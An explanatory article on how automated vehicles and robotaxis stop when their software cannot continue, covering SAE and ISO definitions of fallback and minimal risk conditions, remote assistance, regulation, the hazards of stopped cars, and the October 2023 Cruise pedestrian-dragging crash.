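# Overcautious stopping and minimal-risk fallbacks in automated driving

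## Automated driving and the ways a driverless car can stop

In automated driving, hardware and software perform the whole task of driving a vehicle on public roads. The most visible form is the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Robotaxis sometimes run into situations that their software cannot handle, such as a failed sensor or a confusing pattern of cones set out by a road crew. A human driver usually finds a way to keep going, but a driverless car usually stops. Its developers intend this, and stopping can prevent a crash, but a stopped car also takes up road space and can hold up a bus, commuters or an ambulance. The burden falls partly on the operator and the passengers, and partly on people who never chose to ride in the car. How large is this burden, how is it shared, and do the people who bear it accept it?

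How driverless cars stop has become a bigger question as fleets have grown. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operated in 15 US metropolitan areas that month (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Other companies with automated vehicles on American roads include Tesla, Amazon's Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and the truck developer Aurora. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Pony.ai once tested in California but now operates in China.

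Even a rare kind of stop can happen every day at Waymo's scale. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If one ride in 10,000 ended with a car stuck in the road, there would be about five stuck cars a day in California.

### Levels, the driving task and fallback

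Most of the field's vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving automation into six levels by how the work of driving is divided between person and machine.

At SAE Levels 0 to 2, a human drives. Level 0 covers cars with no sustained automation, even if they can brake by themselves in an emergency. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver keeps watching the road. From Level 3 upward, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 ADS still needs a person ready to take over on request, but a Level 4 ADS does not, so robotaxis with an empty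 driver's seat are generally Level 4. Level 5 would remove the remaining limits on where and when the system can drive. The levels describe what a company designed a feature to do, so a high level is not evidence that the feature works well.

In this vocabulary, the driving task covers steering, accelerating and braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing where or when to travel.

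A Level 4 system performs this task only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers built it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The limit of a domain is not always clear. In another SAE example, a Level 3 highway feature needs clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using its digital map and the car ahead. When they fade again for longer, it prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. SAE leaves it to the ADS to determine when a passing change in conditions has become serious enough for that. A driverless car's caution therefore depends partly on where its developers set the threshold.

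Fallback is the response when the ADS or the vehicle suffers a failure that prevents reliable driving, or when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The response depends on who performs it. A person can often drive on. In an SAE example, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature reaches a crash scene and prompts the human to take over, and the human steers around the wreckage. An ADS that performs its own fallback has the narrower task of bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, draws the same contrast from an ISO specification. Fallback therefore means stopping when nobody on board can take the wheel, which is why problems with stopped cars arise mostly at Level 4.

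### Remote assistance and remote driving

Operators of driverless cars employ staff in remote centres, and SAE distinguishes two roles they might have. In remote assistance, a staff member gives the ADS information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the ADS continues to do all of the driving. In remote driving, the staff member performs some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time and has the authority to overrule the ADS.

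Most of the American operators rely on assistance alone. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff work. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered that Aurora's specialists cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that a truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its cars. It reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet that then numbered 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. That would be too few people for remote driving, but it can work for assistance because the staff answer questions as they come in and do not watch particular cars.

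Tesla told Markey in a letter that its remote staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that it doesn't have to wait in a bad spot for someone to fetch it. Waymo has a more limited tool for high-speed roads, which lets a remote agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo's staff had used the tool only in training.

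Outsiders cannot tell how often robotaxis need this help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that followed the letters, found that all seven companies refused to disclose the figure. It also questioned their assurance that an ADS will ignore bad advice, citing a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave incorrect information.

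### One car at a construction site

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street where a road crew has laid out cones in an unusual way. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses a case like this to explain its system, and the other operators' letters describe broadly similar steps.

The car's sensors detect the cones and the ADS recognizes them, but it isn't confident enough about whether they close the left or the right lane to proceed as normal. The car slows down or comes to a controlled stop, and sends a question to the remote centre. Motional wrote to Markey that its cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly at this point, and that a car can send a proposed plan with its question for a human to approve.

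At Waymo, a dispatching system sends the car's question to a free agent with the right certification. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see how the scene developed. The agent might confirm which lane the cones close, request a particular lane, or propose a path for the ADS to evaluate. Waymo reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and says an answer takes seconds on average. The ADS remains in charge throughout, even when it is only holding the car still and monitoring the traffic. Waymo says the ADS resolves the vast majority of its questions itself before the agent answers.

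When advice arrives, the ADS checks it against the current scene. In one example from Waymo, the car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and moved off once the road was clear. The trip then continues, and the passenger may remember only a short delay near roadworks.

If the connection fails, Waymo's cars keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, while Motional's move to a safe position, or hold the one they have, and come to a controlled stop. If nobody responds to a request, Aurora's trucks pull off the freeway or make some other safe manoeuvre. If the connection works but the advice does not solve the problem, the car may stay where it is. It can sometimes start again by itself later, but other times the operator has to send a person to drive it away.

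### Six events behind the word "freezing"

Most of these outcomes look the same to a driver waiting behind the robotaxi, and news reports tend to call them all "freezing". The word covers at least five kinds of stop. Unnecessary braking is a sixth event, which happens while the car is moving.

| Event | Why the car stops or slows | What ends it | Minimal risk condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yielding | A traffic rule or another road user requires it | The way clears | No |
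| Hesitation | The ADS has not settled on a move, although a safe one is open | The ADS settles the matter by itself | No |
| Pause for remote advice | The ADS has sent a question to a human | Advice arrives, or the ADS finds its own answer | Not in SAE's sense |
| Fallback stop | Something has failed, or the car is leaving its ODD | Repair, recovery or a return to suitable conditions | Yes |
| Immobilization | The ADS cannot continue from an active traffic lane | A human drives or retrieves the car | Sometimes |
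| Unnecessary braking | The ADS reacts to a hazard that is not there | The ADS releases the brakes | No |

Yielding is easier to identify than hesitation. If a robotaxi waits because a crossing guard has stepped into the road, it is doing what any careful driver would do. Calling a stop hesitation requires a judgement that the car waited longer than it needed to. For example, a robotaxi at a junction with failed traffic lights might let several safe gaps go by and then cross without help. An engineer with the car's logs could tell whether those gaps were safe, but a bystander often could not.

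In SAE's example of a pause, an ADS stops because it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. No fallback has occurred and the trip is still under way, so by SAE's definitions the waiting car is not in a minimal risk condition. Operators can use the term more loosely. Motional writes that a car "remains" in a minimal risk condition when staff cannot resolve its situation remotely, which suggests that the company considers the car to be in that condition while it waits for advice.

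The fallback stop is the minimal risk condition in the strict sense. In SAE's example, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard flashers, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and calls for assistance. SAE also accepts a stop in the vehicle's current path of travel, which may be the middle of a busy street.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that operators must now report immobilizations. The state defines an immobilization as a stop in an active travel lane on a public road from which a driverless vehicle cannot continue until a human retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely. A case in Austin, Texas, seems to fit this definition. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that after a shooting,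 a police officer had to climb into a stopped Waymo, disengage the ADS with the company's help and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo says this took less than three minutes.

An immobilized car may or may not be in a minimal risk condition. "Minimal risk condition" refers to how and why the car came to rest, while "immobilized", in California's sense, refers to where it stands and who has to move it. A car that fails and parks itself on the shoulder has reached a minimal risk condition but is not immobilized. A car that fails and stops in a traffic lane until a recovery crew arrives meets both definitions. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, although nothing in the cars had broken.

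Unnecessary braking can cause a collision within seconds, even though it leaves no stationary car on the road. US federal regulators investigated Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, after complaints that its cars braked hard and inappropriately and that other vehicles had hit them from behind. The regulators ended the inquiry in August 2024, after Cruise issued a software recall.

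Even official documents mix these events up. The California paper gives the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example of immobilization, and counts 1,593 occasions on which Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more. Yet it notes that the cars ultimately completed their trips and returned to their depot. Any car that did so without a human driving it was not immobilized under the state's own definition, but was hesitating at a dark traffic signal or waiting for a remote assistant to answer. The total does not show how many stops were of each kind, which matters for reducing them. Extra remote staff would shorten the wait for advice but would not help a car that hesitates without requesting it. Better software can help with both. Waymo's letter to Markey says that improvements to its ADS have materially reduced the number of requests per mile.

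## What the standards mean by a minimal risk condition

The current edition of J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition", reached through fallback by a person or the ADS, that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not limit how much risk may remain or list acceptable places to stop. SAE International presents J3016 as a vocabulary that imposes no requirements. Regulators and other standards bodies have since based requirements on the term, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

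### How the wording changed

The words "stable, stopped" are fairly recent. The definition in SAE International (2016) referred only to "a condition", and SAE kept that wording in 2018. The version history in BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) shows that the British standards body adopted the current wording about ten months before SAE did.

| Date | Source | Kind of state | Risk to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
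| September 2016 | SAE International | A condition | A crash |
| June 2018 | SAE International | A condition | A crash |
| January 2020 | BSI | A state | A collision |
| June 2020 | BSI | A stable, stopped condition | A crash |
| April 2021 | SAE International | A stable, stopped condition | A crash |
| March 2022 | BSI | A stable, stopped condition | A collision or other loss |

Under SAE's 2021 wording, a vehicle must be stopped to be in a minimal risk condition, so a car driving home at low speed with a broken sensor is not in one. SAE calls this kind of restricted driving "limp-home mode" and treats it as part of the fallback that comes before the stop. Under the older wording, someone could have argued that the car was already in a minimal risk condition.

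SAE had already made a less visible change in 2018. Its 2016 definition of fallback let either a user or an ADS respond to a failure by continuing to drive or by reaching a minimal risk condition. Since 2018, only the user has had that choice, and an ADS performing the fallback must reach a minimal risk condition. Together, the two changes mean that a fallback performed by an ADS always ends with a stopped car.

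### Manoeuvres, safe states and failure mitigation

A minimal risk condition is a state. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, defines a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) as one that an ADS makes during fallback to reach that state. Each has its own risks. A car might hit a cyclist on its way to the shoulder, or it might reach the shoulder safely and be hit there by a lorry.

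Neither term implies that the result is safe. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reserves "safe state" for states in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. A minimal risk condition may fall short of that. If a car's axle breaks in the fast lane of a motorway, stopping there may be the least risky option left and still be very dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same distinction and adds that halting a car without analysing its surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to stop in a good place.

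SAE uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for cases in which the fallback itself fails. The vehicle, rather than the ADS, then performs a controlled stop in its path. This applies when a Level 3 user has ignored a takeover request for too long, or when a catastrophe has disabled the ADS. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives an example of each kind of stop. If an axle breaks and the ADS commands a controlled stop in the lane, the car has reached a minimal risk condition. If the main power supply fails and the backup runs out, the ADS is incapacitated and the same stop is failure mitigation.

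A driver stuck behind the car would see no difference between failure mitigation and achieving a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016 is not quite consistent about the distinction. Its text says the two are different, but the caption of a diagram showing a Level 4 vehicle after a complete power failure says that the system achieves a minimal risk condition.

Whether a stopped vehicle is in a minimal risk condition also depends on why it stopped, so two cars could be stopped on the same shoulder with their hazard lights on and only one would qualify. In 2016, SAE's examples of a minimal risk condition included a Level 4 vehicle that leaves the freeway lane and stops because a passenger asked it to. SAE dropped that example in 2018, and the consortium took the view that an emergency stop requested by a passenger is not fallback.

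### Who has to reach it

At Level 3, the person who stands ready to take over is responsible for reaching a minimal risk condition. After asking that person to take over, the ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person decides whether the car needs to stop. Some Level 3 features can also stop the car themselves in favourable circumstances, such as when there is a clear shoulder alongside. SAE does not class these features as Level 4, because they cannot stop the car in every case that requires it.

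At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself whenever one is necessary. Its developers may let a human on board take over instead, or rule this out to reduce the risk of a crash. During the fallback, the ADS may drive with restricted speed or steering and temporarily operate outside its operational design domain. A Level 5 system has no such domain to leave, so only a failure can trigger its fallback.

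These duties depend on someone being able to tell when a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. This is difficult at Level 4 because SAE's notes accept outcomes as different as stopping in the current lane and driving back to the depot. Which outcome applies depends on the failure, the design domain and the conditions at the time.

### The ISO classes of manoeuvre

ISO 23793-1 is more specific about the movement. It applies to light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 and divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The first part of the standard contains requirements and tests for the two simplest types:

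- Type 1, the straight stop, is the most basic. The car brakes to a standstill and remains stable while it does so.
- Type 2, the in-lane stop, adds steering control so that the car comes to rest within its lane.

The difference would matter most on a bend, where a car that only braked in a straight line could drift into the next lane. Shoulder stops are harder, since the car has to find a gap and cross to the edge of the road. A second part of the standard, still in draft, covers shoulder stops.

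The ADS should select the most appropriate type for reducing risk, given the state of the vehicle and the traffic around it. It may change type partway through the manoeuvre, within limits the standard sets. For instance, a car might start towards the shoulder but stop in its lane instead when the steering degrades. ISO gives principles for this decision and leaves the algorithm to developers. It does not specify when an ADS should begin a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers.

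According to ISO, the aim is to stop in the "safest achievable way", which is usually not the quickest, so sudden hard braking is not the normal response. The car may break traffic rules during the manoeuvre if that minimizes the risk, and ISO gives the example of stopping in a lane.

The standard also limits MRMs to cases where the ADS cannot continue the driving task. Once the manoeuvre has started, the ADS cannot return to normal driving automatically. A temporary stop within the design domain, such as a robotaxi pausing at a junction, is not an MRM.

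### Collision or obstruction

SAE's definition mentions only the risk of a crash, and ISO 23793-1 adopts that wording. The definition covers some of the harm that obstruction causes, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can raise the risk of a crash, but it doesn't cover delay. If a car blocks a tram line at walking pace, with no realistic chance of a collision, the definition doesn't count the time the tram's passengers lose.

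BSI's present wording, "a collision or other loss", is broader. Lost time might count as a loss, but the entry does not define the word, and its examples are about the state of the vehicle. In one, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. In another, a low-speed shuttle in a town might halt at once because its forward lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is damaged. BSI does not discuss what the halted shuttle might block.

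Type-approval rules, which a vehicle must satisfy before a manufacturer can sell it in many countries, use yet another term. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, uses the term "minimum risk manoeuvre" for a manoeuvre meant to minimize risks in traffic. The car performs it if the driver does not respond to a request to take over, or after a severe failure. Under the original version of the rule, the car slowed down inside its own lane.

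The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. As quoted by Brettin and colleagues, it defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one "aimed at minimizing risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". This definition equates a minimal risk condition with a safe one, an equation Stolte and colleagues reject. "Risk in traffic" could include more than collisions, but the phrase does not mention obstruction. Initially, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of a type each year. According to a 2026 amending regulation, technical and regulatory progress since 2022 has made large-scale deployment possible, with automated valet parking already available for mass production.

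A broader UN regulation is pending. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The forum adopted one of the two, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, on June 24, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The other, UN Regulation No. 185 on type approval, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the contracting parties of the draft on July 30, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

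The UN text replaces "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which implies only that the risk has gone down. The regulation specifies when an ADS must reach this condition, but not how to get there or where to stop. According to draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, so a car that blocks a lane can still have reached the condition.

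Regulators might not hear about a badly placed stop. Manufacturers must report failures to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 filing in which SAE pointed out that this requirement does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe location, or one that conflicts with other traffic while stopping. A car that stops just past a blind bend has still reached the condition, so the manufacturer would not have to report it as a failure. The regulation also does not define an unsafe location.

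### Smith's criticism

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith had identified a related problem in 2022, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. He argued that J3016 uses one term for both the best stop that a particular ADS can manage and the stop that people should be able to expect from it. He proposed calling them the "attainable" and the "expected" minimal risk condition.

Three of Smith's examples show how the attainable condition can differ from the expected one. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both the best it can attain and all that anyone should expect. The same is true when a blizzard makes a narrow road impassable for everybody. In the third example, a collision with a deer knocks out the car's sensors. The road is open and the car can still move, but the ADS can't detect whether the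 way to the shoulder is clear. The expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, even though stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do. Smith considers this a failure by the ADS, but not necessarily a blameworthy one.

The rule behind the examples is that a car should stop outside the active lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevents it. Shortcomings in the ADS therefore do not change where the car should stop, even if the ADS loses its main power supply and its developers gave it too little backup power.

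Smith also argues that the levels of automation make little sense without such a floor. If a minimal risk condition were whatever state an ADS can achieve in the circumstances, every ADS that reliably stops the car would achieve one, including a system that can only stop in its lane. But Level 4 differs from Level 3 because a Level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, so Level 3 would disappear.

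J3016 offers some support for his reading. In a passage on passengers who demand a stop, SAE writes that the ADS would either achieve a minimal risk condition, for example on an adjacent shoulder, or stop in its path. This wording treats the two as alternatives, although elsewhere the standard accepts a stop in the path as a minimal risk condition.

The main difficulty, as Smith admits, is deciding where the ADS ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. A brake actuator could belong to either, and the boundary will be harder to draw in vehicles designed for automation from the start. But J3016 already relies on this boundary to define failure mitigation, so his proposal does not introduce a new problem. The proposal would also settle many of the cases that matter in cities. For example, a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane because its software cannot interpret some cones would not meet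 the expected condition if it could have reached an empty kerbside space.

### Ranking the places to stop

Smith also proposed a hierarchy of stopping places: in place in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a parking lot, and in front of a hospital emergency department. As the last item shows, the best place to stop may depend on who is in the car.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's 2019 paper contains a simpler ranking with two categories, "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path". An ADS should normally leave the driving lane and park, but a stop in the path is valid when parking is impossible or less safe. The consortium lists heavy traffic, a flooded road, a sudden white-out and crash damage among the possible reasons. It also includes a large-scale conflict between redundant sensors, which Smith would presumably class as a failure of the ADS. The consortium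 asks standards developers to write criteria for when a car should stop in its lane instead of parking. It also recommends that a car be able to make a controlled stop at every point in its design domain and then stay stationary without electrical power.

In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) start from how an ADS can fail rather than where it can stop. They argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because an ADS can degrade in many ways and a single planned response will suit only some of them. They would judge whether a condition is acceptable by the risk of the position, how often cars end up there, and how readily the situation can be resolved. The last two matter a great deal for a large fleet. A stop in a quiet side street might be harmless if it happened once a year but intolerable if it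 happened every evening, particularly if each stop took an hour to clear.

### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Most of this work considers only what happens until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, ask what should happen next and find that the rules give little guidance. EU law lets a fully automated vehicle leave a minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator, or both confirm that the cause is gone. ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes driving. Under the German and Swiss rules, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres the ADS proposes for returning to traffic. If the ADS cannot move off by itself, Swiss law allows only a driver at the scene to move the vehicle. None of these rules specifies what to do when the cause persists, or when the fault is partial, such as the loss of a backup power supply the car does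 not currently need.

The remote operator then has three options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or have it limp to a better place. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is badly placed, so there is strong pressure to move it, but the connection might drop halfway or the faulty car might swerve into a faster lane. A car on the hard shoulder is usually better off, and an operator may reasonably leave it there even after the fault has cleared, because rejoining fast traffic from a standstill is also risky. In towns, speeds are lower and the decision is less urgent, though Kröger and Brettin still advise moving the car out of the lane if that is safe.

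The researchers compiled nearly 30 reasons why a car might begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, and worked through five of them in "scenario trees", diagrams that branch at yes-or-no questions such as whether backup power is available. In some branches, the operator must choose between staying and moving when both carry an unacceptable risk. The exercise was small, with two brainstorming sessions and at most eight participants. It covered private cars, not robotaxi fleets, and assigned no probabilities, so it is better evidence that operators face hard decisions than of how often they do.

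Kröger and Brettin suggest dealing with such cases before the trip begins. If a minimal risk manoeuvre on a certain road would leave the car in an unacceptable position, that road might not belong in the car's operational design domain, even if the ADS can drive it well. Brettin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to remote operation. They describe a car that reaches a construction site outside its domain and continues under a remote operator's guidance. If the connection fails there, the ADS may be unable to perform a proper manoeuvre. They would therefore allow remote operation only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the connection. For robotaxis, a strict version of this rule could exclude narrow city streets that have nowhere to stop except the traffic lane.

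## Is a stopped car a safe car?

Whether stopping makes a driverless car safer depends on where the car stands and how long it stays there. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, describe the usual reasoning for stopping: a car that moves less interacts less with its surroundings, so it has fewer chances to hit something. They object that this assumes the surroundings can adapt to a stationary car. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

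1. Less motion means less energy in a crash.
2. Other road users can see a stationary car and avoid it.
3. Waiting costs little.
4. Help arrives soon.

All four are reasonable on a quiet residential street in daylight, but each can fail elsewhere.

### Testing the premises

Stopping makes physical sense when the main danger is that the driverless car will hit someone. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 10 mph has a ninth of the energy it had at 30 mph, and a stopped car cannot run anyone over. The ADS therefore has a strong reason to stop if it can no longer locate people.

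The case for stopping is weaker when the danger comes from behind. The severity of a rear-end crash depends on the closing speed, Δ*v*, which is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. If two cars of equal mass *m* collide and stay together, the energy that goes into damage is ¼*m*(Δ*v*)². Suppose both cars weigh 2,000 kg and the rear one is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph). The damage energy is 12.5 kilojoules if the front car is travelling at 25 metres per second, and 450 kilojoules, or 36 times as much, if it has stopped. On a street where the rear car is travelling at 25 mph, hitting a stopped car puts about 62 kilojoules into damage.

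Most drivers avoid stationary vehicles. City drivers pass delivery vans and stopped buses all day, and hazard lights help. But drivers need enough distance to react and brake. Most respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead but take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, according to a research review by the engineering consultancy Exponent for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. With the slower night-time reaction, a driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a typical hard stop on a dry road, needs 30 to 45 metres to stop from 25 mph and 125 to 155 metres from 67 mph.

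A stationary car can also raise the risk of crashes that don't involve it. In 2024, several driverless cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. According to Tandon and colleagues, the stopped cars also reduced how far ahead human drivers could see.

Crash records for automated vehicles contain little information on how often drivers hit a car that has stopped in a live lane. The California State Assembly cites an analysis in which 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Those include crashes with cars that were moving, braking or waiting at a light, so the figure does not isolate the risk to a car that has been stopped in a lane for ten minutes. Simulation gives some evidence about the risk while the car is still braking. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier work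 in which several of them modelled a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback could be unsafe.

The strongest argument for the third premise is that waiting accepts a small, certain loss to reduce the chance of a terrible one. A passenger who arrives ten minutes late has lost little compared with someone who breaks a leg. But the loss grows with the number of people held up behind the car, and with how urgently they need to get through, as when one of them is driving an ambulance. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's county transportation authority told the state that reported robotaxi failures were concentrated downtown, at intersections, and on streets with transit or cycle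 routes. Busy streets also have more witnesses, so the reports may exaggerate this pattern.

Waymo's remote assistants answer within seconds on average, which is enough if the ADS only needs advice. A car that cannot drive has to wait for someone to reach it, and according to the same letter, unplanned stops can last from minutes to hours. A longer wait also increases the risk of a collision. If the chance that someone hits the car is small and the same in every minute, a one-hour stop carries about 20 times the risk of a three-minute stop.

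### Places where stopping can be the wrong response

The assumptions behind treating a stopped car as safe are all less likely to hold in a live motorway lane. Closing speeds are high, drivers do not expect a stationary car, a queue forms quickly, and the recovery crew has to work beside fast traffic.

A stopped car is not safe on a rail crossing, because a train cannot steer around it and may be unable to stop even if the driver sees it in good time. A car that develops a fault on the tracks should therefore clear them before it stops, if it can move at all. California now requires operators to state in each immobilization report whether the car stopped on rail tracks, according to the California State Assembly.

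Many tunnels have no shoulder, so a car that stops there after a fault blocks a traffic lane. If there is a fire, the stopped car may also trap people behind it in the smoke. Driving out of the tunnel before stopping is usually safer, provided that the automated driving system (ADS) can still steer and detect its surroundings.

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium treats a flooded road as a good reason to stop in the lane. That makes sense when the water is ahead, but staying put is dangerous if the water is rising around the car. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues argue in *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* that a car that has stopped in severe weather may need to move again if conditions get worse, and that the ADS should be able to reassess. This is hard to reconcile with ISO 23793-1, which requires human interaction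 before the car resumes driving.

The consortium lists a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers and a danger outside the car as reasons someone might press an emergency stop button. Stopping lets passengers escape a fire, but if an attacker is outside, it can take away their best protection, the car's ability to leave. A human driver would probably drive off, but an ADS cannot if it is programmed not to move while someone stands close in front of it.

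### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

In these cases the car should have kept moving, or moved again. A crash in San Francisco shows the opposite danger.

At 9:29 pm on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane of Cyril Magnin Street to cross Market Street. A human-driven Nissan waited in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

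Exponent, which Cruise had hired to find the technical causes, reconstructed the sequence from the robotaxi's data:

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The ADS begins to command steering and braking, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
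| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with the pedestrian underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It also calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided the impact if it had commanded braking at the moment she landed in the lane. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) gives the second finding more weight in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, and adds that the robotaxi had been accelerating towards her while she was still crossing its lane.

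The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. During the second movement, the robotaxi reached 7.7 mph.

### Why the robotaxi pulled over

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision, the company's ADS would in many cases pull the car over out of traffic, and in others keep it where it was. The response depended on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the impact seemed. In this crash, the ADS would have made an emergency stop if it had correctly identified a frontal impact. Instead, it recorded a side impact and responded with a milder "outermost lane stop".

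The ADS made this mistake because it located the impact using the object's track just before the collision. At that moment, the lidar sensors used for this could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the ADS placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. Exponent found that the failure to recognize her as a person did not contribute, because the collision system treated every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian.

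In a second error, the ADS did not recognize that the robotaxi already met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. The car was in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the car drove on to look for a place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman regards the problem as one of functional insufficiencies, the safety engineering term for shortfalls in a system's specification or performance when nothing has broken. A basic check on the car's own motion ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, the left rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the ADS entered a degraded state that required it to stop. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

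Cruise's remote staff could not have prevented the second movement, because the car had already begun to pull over by the time a three-second video reached them (Fortune, 2024). Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance, regardless of public pressure to clear the road. He says it should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath. The remote connection to the Cruise car opened within five seconds, so even a short wait would have given staff a chance to look.

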